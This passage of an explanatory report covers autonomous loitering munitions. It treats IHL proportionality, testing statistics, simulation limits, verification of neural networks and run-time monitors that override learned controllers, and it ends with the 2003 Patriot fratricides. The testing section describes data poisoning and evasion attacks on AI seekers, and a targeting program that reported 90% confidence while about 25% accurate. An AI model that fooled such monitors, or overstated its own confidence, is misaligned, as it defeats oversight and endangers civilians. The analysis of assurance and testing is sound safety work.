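The commander can also launch one munition first and see what it hits. If all ten munitions share the same errors, the first will strike any object that the others would have mistaken for a target. If she then holds back the remaining nine, the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 0.4 to 0.04. But this gives the other radar crews time to switch off their radars, and it only works if somebody can quickly tell her what the first munition destroyed.

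### Why the number does not settle proportionality

Proportionality compares expected civilian harm, meaning deaths, injuries and damage to property, with anticipated military advantage. The figure of 0.4 wrong strikes measures neither. A wrong strike on an unattended weather radar might kill nobody but might leave a coastal town without storm warnings. The ICRC says that a commander must count such indirect harm whenever she can reasonably foresee it, however distant in time or place.

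The figure also leaves out harm to people near the real targets. If an air-defence radar stands beside a clinic, a strike that correctly hits the radar may still kill patients. Even if a better seeker reduced the error rate to zero, a commander would still have to estimate this harm for each place where a radar might be.

Destroying the radars may save a dozen aircrews, or it may bring little military advantage because the radars are obsolete sets that the enemy has stopped using. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, provided that the attack is a finite event with defined limits. It would be inconsistent to judge the advantage this way but the risk one encounter at a time. A chance of 0.002 per encounter adds up when she launches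 ten munitions into 200 encounters.

Some of the risk may not belong in the proportionality calculation, which concerns incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. A munition that dives on a weather radar has hit the wrong target, which raises the question of whether the attack was indiscriminate. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" and tells users to consider the risk of error, so it presumably doesn't mean literally its requirement that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, which no weapon with an error rate above zero could meet. Still, it is hard to argue that a commander couldn't reasonably expect a strike on a civilian object when the chance of one is one in three. The ICRC also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A square with 20 civilian transmitters would fail that test however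 good the seeker was.

### Targets that are military by nature

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars usually qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel full of soldiers by use. If the soldiers leave, the hotel is no longer a military objective.

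The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its main argument is that the commander has to classify the target at launch, before the strike, so she should use these weapons only against objects whose legal status will probably not change in between. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. The bus's shape and heat signature are the same on both trips, so a better sensor wouldn't help. An object's purpose is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do.

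Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones, as with the submarine and the merchant ship. If there is doubt, the law presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian, and a commander can hardly overcome that presumption for an unknown truck an hour in advance. The ICRC says that the restriction matches current practice and would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone develops autonomous weapons for other kinds of target.

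The restriction would prevent some militarily useful attacks. Armies move much of their fuel and ammunition in ordinary trucks, and some armed groups own hardly anything that is military by nature. A commander could not send an autonomous weapon against supply trucks on a desert road, even if she had good grounds for thinking that no civilian vehicle would use it that night. The restriction also does not remove several other dangers. The ten munitions comply with it because they search for military radars, but they still have a 33% chance of hitting something else. Even a tank may stop being a lawful target if destroying it no longer offers any advantage. But the restriction does address the failure that the other limits handle worst, in which the weapon correctly matches an object whose status has changed.

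The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, gradually dropped this restriction from its drafts. A November 2024 draft would have restricted use to objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36, in its briefing note *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, described the clause as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, a problem it thought needed much fuller treatment. By December 2025 the group's text referred only to "military objects", a looser term than the treaty's "military objectives", and did not mention nature. The July 2026 draft had no such restriction, and in August the ICRC proposed putting it back.

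### The states that reject fixed limits

Some governments oppose any limit that goes beyond what IHL already requires. Türkiye accepted the September report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye also said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

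The United States objected to human control, the idea from which many of the limits derive. At the March session, its delegation refused to accept the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations thought this too weak. A commander who thought carefully about her munitions and then launched them with no time limit might satisfy the American phrase, although it would be hard to say she controlled them. Other delegations opposed concepts such as human control because existing IHL does not contain them. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, whatever words the older treaties use.

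These governments have a reasonable objection to fixed numerical limits. A treaty that capped every search at 100 square kilometres would be too strict over the open ocean and far too loose in a city, where even one square kilometre may contain thousands of people. The drafts avoided this problem by naming the kinds of limit and leaving the values open. A state that already requires its commanders to set an area and a time for each launch would give up very little by accepting these drafts.

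The "by nature" restriction is different because it would forbid some attacks that IHL now allows. Its supporters have to argue that commanders will misjudge targets such as trucks and hotels often enough to justify also forbidding the attacks they would have judged correctly. The ICRC's argument that the status of these targets can change makes this plausible, but it is based on how the targets change rather than on a record of autonomous attacks against them.

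## Testing whether the weapon behaves as expected

The commander's calculations for her ten munitions all assumed that the seeker wrongly attacks a civilian object once in 500 encounters, which is an invented figure. For a real weapon, testers have to supply that figure and the conditions in which it holds. The commander sees almost none of their work, but may have to rely on their results for a launch she can't take back.

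The US Department of Defense has published detailed guidance on testing autonomous weapons. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is non-binding advice for government test teams. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding on those teams and covers the later tests that show whether a system works in realistic military use.

### Deciding what to test

Testers begin by writing down where the weapon will operate and what counts as an error. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, incomplete, subjective or untestable. "The munition shall avoid civilian radars" is one example. A testable version would list the civilian transmitters, distances, terrain, weather and jamming, and would state the highest acceptable error rate. If the list omits ships' navigation radars, the tests will probably omit them too, and even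 a perfect score won't show how the munition behaves near a harbour.

No programme can test every combination of conditions. According to the guidebook, an autonomous system might meet "billions to trillions" of them. Just 15 factors with five settings each give about 30 billion combinations, which would take more than 900 years to simulate at one run per second.

Testers therefore have to choose a sample. Repeating one set of conditions many times measures only how much the system varies in those conditions. A better design changes several factors at once, in a pattern that lets analysts separate their effects. In one version, every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which takes only a few dozen runs for 15 factors. This design would catch a seeker that fails whenever rain coincides with low altitude, but it could easily miss one that fails only when rain, low altitude and a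 nearby power line coincide.

A test design that spreads runs evenly over the conditions is good for finding faults, but it doesn't show how often they will occur in use. To estimate that, testers have to sample each condition roughly in proportion to how often the weapon will encounter it.

### Testing the parts

Engineers can test a seeker on a bench by feeding it recorded signals and counting its mistakes. They usually report its recall, which is the share of real target radars it recognises, and its precision, which is the share of its claimed matches that are correct. Precision also depends on how many other transmitters are present, so a seeker with high precision on the bench may have lower precision over a busy port.

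Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train and tune a model on their own data and share a further test set with the testers. The testers also hold an independent set that the developers never see. Developers who had seen it could adjust the model until it passed, without making it any better at recognising radars. The independent set can't contain any example from the other sets and must include some examples unlike the training data.

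Bench results apply only to the trained version of the model that was tested. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. Compressing a model to fit a munition's small processor can also change its behaviour, so testers need to examine the version the weapon will carry.

Even then, a weapon made of good parts can perform badly. The seeker might identify a radar correctly while a navigation error places the radar just outside a no-attack circle when it is actually inside. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

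### How many error-free encounters are enough

Suppose the seeker has a probability *p* of making a wrong attack each time it encounters a civilian object, and that the encounters are independent. The probability that it makes no wrong attack is 1 − *p* for one encounter and (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* encounters.

The testers want to rule out an error rate of *p* or worse. If the rate really were *p*, an error-free run of *n* encounters would be a fluke with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. They choose *n* so that this probability is no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they want. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(1 − *C*), and so

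*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. For 95% confidence and an error rate of 0.002, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.998, or 1,497 encounters without an error. (At 95% confidence, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation.)

If one error occurs, the testers need a longer run to support the same claim. They must make *n* large enough that a seeker with error rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of making one error or none. The table shows the results for three error rates, along with the risk each rate would leave in the commander's original plan, with 200 independent encounters.

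| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no errors | Encounters needed with one error | Chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 87% |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | about 2,370 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 2% |

Reducing the commander's risk from one in three to one in fifty therefore takes about 20 times as much testing and a much better seeker.

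"95% confidence" means that a seeker with an error rate of exactly 0.002 would pass only one test in 20. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a seeker that bad, one would pass on average. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the seeker meets the standard.

The test also fails many good seekers. One with an error rate of 0.001, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,497 encounters without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about one in 14,000. A manufacturer whose seeker fails after a single error will be tempted to ask for more encounters instead of redesigning it. If the testers agree, and continue to 2,370 encounters only when they have seen one error in the first 1,497, a seeker with an error rate of 0.002 has two ways to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The guidebook recommends sequential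 testing, in which each round builds on the last, because it can save a lot of effort. But the testers have to set the stopping rule before they start and include it in the calculation.

### What simulation can add

Few programmes could afford 29,956 live encounters, so most of the evidence for very low error rates has to come from simulation. However, simulated runs are often not independent. Suppose engineers build 15 scenes, run each one 100 times with only slight changes to the electrical noise, and see no errors in 1,500 runs. If the seeker handles one version of a scene correctly, it will almost certainly handle the other 99 correctly too. The runs therefore don't satisfy the requirement for an error rate of one in 500, although 1,500 independent runs would.

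Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scene and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scene. If *ρ* is 0.9, the 1,500 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Seventeen independent runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 16%.

This matters for the ten munitions because their seekers may mistake every transmitter of a particular civilian model for the target. More runs against the models already in the simulator won't reveal confusion with a model that is missing from it. If 40 models are in use in the region, the testers would do better to obtain recordings of all 40 than to infer from a sample which ones cause confusion.

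A simulator can also differ from the real world, a problem engineers call the "reality gap". A simulated weather radar might produce a clean signal, while a real one picks up echoes from hills and buildings. The same error is present in every run, so more runs don't average it out. Engineers like to run simulations faster than real time, but this can give misleading results, because some decision software works properly only at normal speed.

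The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulator and comparing both the average and the spread of the results with those from live tests. It prefers simulators that the government owns, so that the developer isn't assessing its own work. It believes simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

Simulation is most useful for finding faults. Testers can use a program to search for the conditions in which the seeker starts to fail, then try those conditions with real equipment. They shouldn't put the search results into the formula above, because the search is designed to find the hardest cases.

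At the UN in September 2026, states disagreed about how a draft paragraph on testing should treat simulations. According to the UN transcript, the expert group's chair explained that successive changes had limited testing to simulations so that no battleground would become a testing ground. He acknowledged that it was still unclear what made a simulation realistic. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to require "realistic" simulations, which Ukraine's delegate took to mean reproducing the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", because delegates could not assume that every weapon needed them to establish its performance. That is reasonable for a mine's pressure fuse, which a factory can test physically by the thousand, but less persuasive for a learned seeker, whose rarest and most dangerous encounters are hard to stage without simulation.

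### Proof instead of sampling

However many encounters testers sample, some cases between them remain untested. Engineers can try to cover those cases with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. This can work well for small pieces of conventional software. For example, engineers might prove that the code that enforces no-attack circles never permits an attack on coordinates inside a circle.

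Neural networks are harder to check. In a common design, each unit outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any one on-off pattern, the network reduces to a set of linear equations that a computer can check quickly. But *n* units can have up to 2^*n* patterns, which is about a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

A long-established benchmark is a set of networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 such units and five inputs. Researchers have been able to prove useful properties of these networks because good solvers can discard most patterns without examining each one. But no known method avoids the exponential growth in every case, and a network that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of thousands of inputs.

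A quicker method calculates bounds on each unit's output and carries them through the network. The true output always falls within these bounds, but they can be too loose to be useful. Suppose two units each output something between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The calculated range is −1 to 1, even if the first two outputs are always equal and the true result is always 0. Engineers can apply this method to much larger networks, but mostly to show that small disturbances to a particular input won't change the network's answer.

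The 2025 guidebook lists both obstacles among the limitations of formal verification, which can require too much computation for large, complex systems and may not suit systems that interact in complex ways with the physical world. Engineers can only prove what they can state precisely. They might prove that the seeker's output for one recorded signal stays the same if every measurement shifts by up to 1%, but they can't prove that it never attacks a weather radar, because nobody has a formula that identifies all weather radars.

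### Live trials

A live trial exposes the whole weapon to real radio noise, vibration and weather. A cheaper trial of the munitions would leave out the warhead and use a reusable aircraft to carry the seeker past real transmitters, while engineers recorded which ones it would have attacked. If each flight passed 20 civilian transmitters, 75 flights would give 1,500 encounters. These would still be partly dependent, since all the encounters on one flight share the same weather and seeker. Testing for an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 1,500 flights, or 30,000 encounters.

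Live firings are too few to rule out rare errors. Fifty firings without a wrong strike rule out only error rates above about 6%. Live firings are much better for exposing a bad simulator or parts that don't work together. The manual also instructs testers to connect live systems to simulated ones, so that a real munition in flight could respond to simulated enemies or to simulated failures too dangerous to stage for real.

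Trials can also test the users. Under the manual, testers evaluate how far a user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. This comes close to measuring predictability directly. Testers could give operators a map and the mission parameters, ask which transmitters the munitions will attack, and compare their answers with the trial results.

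### An opponent who tries to deceive it

Ordinary trials don't reveal how the munitions respond to an enemy's decoys and disguised radars, so an opposing team has to build some and test the munitions against them. The manual also requires tests of a system's survivability and lethality to include several attacks on the AI itself. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. In evasion, the attacker presents inputs that the model will misread. Interrogation means querying a system to learn how it responds, which an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition could do for months. Extraction means using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data.

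The formula for error-free encounters is of little use here, because it assumes a fixed error rate and an enemy will try to raise it. If the team deceives the seeker in eight attempts out of ten, the testers know that a weakness exists and roughly how hard it was to find, but not how often an enemy will find it. They can report how long the team worked, what equipment it had and how much it knew about the seeker. If the team fails, an enemy may still succeed, because, as the Department of Defense acknowledges, the team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

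### When the conditions differ from the tests

Every error rate in this section holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use, can make even a correctly calculated test result useless.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under perfect conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The US Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, although it reported 90% confidence.

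The 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not a test result or a figure its users had come to believe. A safeguard that permitted attacks only above 85% confidence might therefore have done little good, since the program's confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell sharply. Simpson didn't say how many trials there were, so the 25% is a rough figure. He blamed the training data. Armed forces find that problem hard to fix because they have few pictures of enemy missiles from unusual angles. They increasingly generate artificial ones, which can fill gaps in the data but may also bring the reality gap into training.

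Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in surveillance imagery, was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Military Times reported these figures, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's analysts can discard a bad identification, but nobody could do that for a munition that had lost its data link. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

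Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI planning aids made subtle mistakes in a US Air Force experiment that year, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. This is only indirect evidence about weapons, because a planning aid does a different job from a seeker. But it suggests that testers who look only for absurd behaviour will miss errors that an expert would catch.

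A small change in conditions can greatly increase the commander's risk of a wrong strike. Suppose one of the 20 civilian objects in her square is a new model of transmitter that the testers never tried, and the seeker mistakes it for the target one time in four. The tested error rate of 0.002 still holds for the other 19. If each of the ten munitions encounters every object once, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.4 to about 2.9, and the chance of at least one rises from 33% to 96% if the errors are independent.

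Users can cause a shift themselves by using a weapon for new tasks. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon has to cope with a new task largely without that human help, and tests on its old task don't show that it can.

Under the manual, testers should measure how closely their data match the operational environment and make it possible to detect drift in the data quickly. They can do this for differences they know how to measure, such as those in temperature or signal strength. An unfamiliar transmitter whose signal looks ordinary is much harder to detect.

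### Reporting the result

If testers report only "an error rate below 0.002", the commander can't tell whether it applies to her attack. A more useful report would state that they saw no errors in 1,497 independent encounters with 40 models of civilian transmitter, and that the tests took place over farmland and open sea, in rain but not snow, and without jamming. It would also give the software version and explain how the opposing team had deceived the seeker. The commander would then know that she had no test evidence to support using the weapon in a snowbound town. The manual requires something similar called "model cards", which are short documents describing a model's capabilities, limitations and performance in various conditions.

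Users should neither trust a weapon more than its record justifies nor ignore it when it performs well. The Department of Defense's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), includes this "calibrated trust" among the things to test. An armed force can encourage it by certifying a weapon for particular tasks. For example, it might clear the munitions for use over open sea but withhold clearance for coastal towns until testers had evidence from such places.

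A National Academies study for the US Air Force concluded that end-users or operators, as much as developers and testers, define how much testing is enough. That is partly right, since a commander attacking ships far from land can tolerate errors that would be disastrous near a port. But the civilians at risk from a wrong strike have no part in that decision, and a user under pressure may accept weak evidence.

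Testing probably has to continue after the weapon enters service. The 2025 guidebook says that complete testing before fielding is often impossible, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare, and recommends monitoring and further tests afterwards. For an autonomous weapon, some of the new data would come from real strikes. This is in tension with the UN chair's wish to keep testing off the battlefield, although recording what a weapon does in combat is different from sending it there as an experiment.

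### Frontier models and the Pentagon

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can perform a far wider range of tasks than a seeker that recognises one type of radar, so testers would have much more behaviour to cover. In February 2026 the reliability of frontier models became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the guardrails they needed did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve their reliability, and that the department had not accepted. ("Department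 of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow unrestricted use of its technology and threatened to cancel its contract, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). By Amodei's account, the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". It also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Military officials raised the possibility of using a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply, DW (2026) reported.

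Amodei's judgement deserves some weight, because Anthropic knows its models well and was risking the loss of a large customer. But his statement contains no error rates or test conditions, so outsiders can't check it, and it concerned the models available in February 2026. The demand for "any lawful use" doesn't address his judgement about reliability, since the law sets no numerical standard for it.

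The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from its research and engineering office, says that comprehensive testing is challenging for many AI components and that the methods for assessing them are still emerging. The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testers have the most mature procedures for it. It excludes generative AI, the category that includes Claude, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both once it had mature procedures for testing them.

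## Keeping the weapon within its limits during use

Testers cannot try everything a weapon might do, so engineers also need a way to keep it within its limits in flight. Aviation engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades, mostly to stop aircraft from hitting the ground or each other. They often add a second, much simpler component that can overrule the main, complicated one.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

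In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds as his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person, ordinary software or a neural network, flies the aircraft. A run-time monitor watches the aircraft and the controller's commands. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, a backup controller takes over and performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already shown to be safe. A switching condition determines when the backup takes over.

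The switch to the backup has to happen before the aircraft reaches the limit, while the backup can still keep it from crossing. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour can't brake in time. A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the backup must take over while at least that much distance remains. Some monitors handle more complicated cases by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current position and switching while it would still work. Since a winged munition can't stop in mid-air, its backup can be to circle over a place where circling is safe.

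Because the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, engineers can update the controller without verifying the monitor again. This is useful if the controller includes learned software that nobody can fully verify. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The method's guarantees also depend on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and they fail if the real aircraft behaves too differently from the model.

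Airliners already use a version of this arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747, and the simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's range of safe flight.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a gentler form of run-time assurance on a modified F-16. The system gradually blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit. The team ran 14 tests over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and the area the jet could enter. The limits held every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. If the tests were independent, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19% at 95% confidence, so most of the case for the system has to come from the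 mathematics behind it. The tests used a human pilot, although the design can also supervise an AI controller.

A monitor is much less useful if it can fail along with the system it supervises. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that commercial drones usually run their geofence, the software that keeps them inside an area, on the same processor and sensors as the autopilot, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. NASA's alternative, Safeguard, is a separate unit with its own positioning equipment. Its engineers mathematically proved many of its core functions correct, then checked the actual code against 500 areas with 200 test points each. A weapon's monitor would also need its own copy of the mission parameters that the primary controller could not overwrite.

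### Where to draw the boundary

Safeguard uses three nested boundaries. When the drone reaches the innermost one, Safeguard sends a warning so that the drone can turn away. At the middle one, it sends a signal to end the flight. The drone must never cross the outermost one. The gaps between the boundaries change with the drone's motion, because a fast drone needs more room.

The same reasoning applies to the ten loitering munitions. Suppose one is flying at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its authorised area. The monitor and controls take two seconds to respond, during which the munition travels 100 metres. It then turns with a radius of 150 metres, so it gets another 150 metres closer to the edge before flying parallel to it.

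The munition may also be closer to the edge than its instruments indicate. Suppose its starting position was wrong by up to 30 metres, and the enemy has jammed satellite navigation for the past 20 minutes. It has had to estimate its position from its own measured movements, and small errors in these have accumulated to as much as 300 metres. In the worst case all four distances add up:

100 + 150 + 30 + 300 = 580 metres.

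The programmed boundary must therefore lie at least 580 metres inside the authorised one. All these figures are assumptions, and a real margin would need to be larger. For example, a tailwind of 15 metres per second would add about 110 metres by carrying the munition further during the delay and the turn.

In a 10-by-10-kilometre square, a 580-metre margin on every side removes about 22% of the search area. More than half of that margin comes from navigation drift, which continues to grow. If the drift grew steadily, it would reach 1,350 metres after 90 minutes, which would increase the margin to 1,630 metres and leave the munition less than half of the square. A fixed boundary would either waste search area at the start or be unsafe by the end, so the monitor should tighten it as the time without satellite navigation increases.

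This margin keeps the munition inside the area, but a munition near the edge could still dive on a transmitter outside it, so the monitor must also check the target's estimated position. The no-attack circles around hospitals need a similar allowance. If the munition may fly over a circle but not strike inside it, the turn radius matters less, but the allowance must still cover the 330 metres of position error and any error in locating the source of the signal.

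### What a monitor can't check

A monitor can enforce limits on area, time and number of shots because it can compare a measurement with a stored value. The measurement may be slightly wrong, as the boundary calculation shows, but engineers can estimate the error and leave a margin.

The monitor has no stored value it can use to check whether a target is lawful. That depends partly on what the target is, which the seeker has already estimated by matching the signal to the target profile. If the monitor relies on that estimate, it won't catch the seeker's mistakes. *Certified Control* makes the general point that a monitor can be trusted to enforce safety only if its check is sufficient to ensure it. Checking that a strike is inside the square doesn't ensure that it hits a military radar.

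Giving the monitor its own classifier might catch some errors, especially if it used a different sensor, such as a camera. But recognising a radar vehicle in a camera image probably takes learned software, so the monitor would no longer be simple enough to verify fully, and it would make errors of its own. Even if both classifiers identified the radar correctly, that would not settle whether destroying it was worth the expected harm to people nearby.

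The original plan for the ten munitions had a 33% chance of at least one wrong strike, with 20 civilian look-alikes in the square. A perfect boundary monitor would leave that figure unchanged, because all 20 are inside the boundary. The monitor could help if the commander's staff mapped some of the look-alikes and drew a no-attack circle around each. If they mapped 15, the munitions could attack only the other five by mistake, and the chance of a wrong strike would fall to about 10%. The monitor could enforce the circles because they depend on location, which it can check, rather than on what an object is. But this only works for objects that have been found and stay in place, and the circles would also protect any military radar inside them.

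### Ways to end an attack

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists timely deactivation by people "and/or" mechanisms that disable the weapon automatically. A state could therefore use only one of these methods, although each creates a different danger.

Recall lets a person act on new information, such as a report that refugees have entered the area. It requires a working link and enough time for the order to take effect, and the munition then has to fly somewhere safe with a live warhead. An enemy who can imitate the recall signal can send the munitions away. The operator's own orders may also have no effect. In August 2010 an American MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington.

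A self-deactivating munition makes its own warhead safe, for example when its time runs out. This works without a communications link but leaves explosives on the ground. A farmer who finds the munition can't tell whether the mechanism worked, and enemy engineers may be able to recover the seeker.

Self-destruction avoids leaving an intact warhead behind, but the explosion happens wherever the munition is. If the munition is over a village, self-destruction may kill people it would otherwise have flown past. The monitor therefore needs to check the munition's location before ending the flight, and may need to steer it to an empty area first.

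Simply cutting the engine is no better. A munition that lost power at an altitude of 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres per second would travel about 700 metres forward before it hit the ground, assuming no lift or air resistance. That is further than the 580-metre margin, and with its wings intact the munition could glide for kilometres. NASA (2020) deliberately ended multirotor drone flights in the air to study how the drones fall, including the effects of wind and of propellers that keep spinning after the power is off. Such measurements would help engineers decide where a munition can safely end its flight.

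Designers must also decide what a munition does when it loses its radio link. It might return, circle, end its flight or continue the attack. The patent *System and apparatus for assured Limitation of flight operations* describes a drone with a termination unit that receives four "safe" signals. One indicates that communication is working, another that nobody has ordered the flight to end, and the other two that the drone isn't about to cross its position or altitude limits. If the drone ended its flight whenever the first signal stopped, anyone who jammed the link could bring it down.

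If the munition circles with its warhead disabled, the link has time to return, but the munition will eventually run out of fuel and need another way to end its mission. Continuing the attack has the most military value, since enemies are likely to jam communications around the places they most want to protect. But it also leaves the munition without a human supervisor when satellite navigation may be failing too. A commander should permit it only if she would have been willing to launch the munition with no link at all.

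### People as the last check

A person can notice things that a simple monitor can't, such as an ambulance in a camera image. How much this helps depends on how long the person has, how many weapons they supervise and whether they are willing to disagree with the machine.

Suppose a munition finds a matching signal three kilometres away and flies towards it at 50 metres per second. The operator has at most a minute to decide. If checking a match takes 20 seconds, one operator can check three in that minute. If all ten munitions report matches at once, the operator won't have time to check the other seven. Those seven have to wait if each strike needs approval, but they attack unchecked if the system lets strikes go ahead unless somebody objects. Adding munitions without adding operators can therefore prevent effective supervision, even when the operator is still able to abort strikes.

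Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output, and an accurate machine can make it worse. If a seeker is right 199 times in 200, its operator will see about 200 matches, on average, before the first wrong one, and by then may be used to agreeing. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS recommended that states prevent and reduce automation bias as much as possible, and separately called for understandable interfaces and training.

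Hawley (2017) is a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, he argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, because they lose both their alertness and their understanding of the situation. He doubts that training can fully solve this problem. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may intervene so often that they can't cope with a large missile attack.

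### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot requires a human operator to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on its flight profile and other features, including its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The programmed criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much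 narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and the crew had no access to the wider picture of the airspace.

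The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", following existing procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command found no negligence. A monitor that enforced those rules would therefore have allowed the launch, because the error was in the classification the rules depended on. The British inquiry also criticised the rules, finding that they weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this kind of mistake.

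On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. The operators became more confident with each report because they treated the reports as independent confirmation, although similar equipment can make the same error in two places. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

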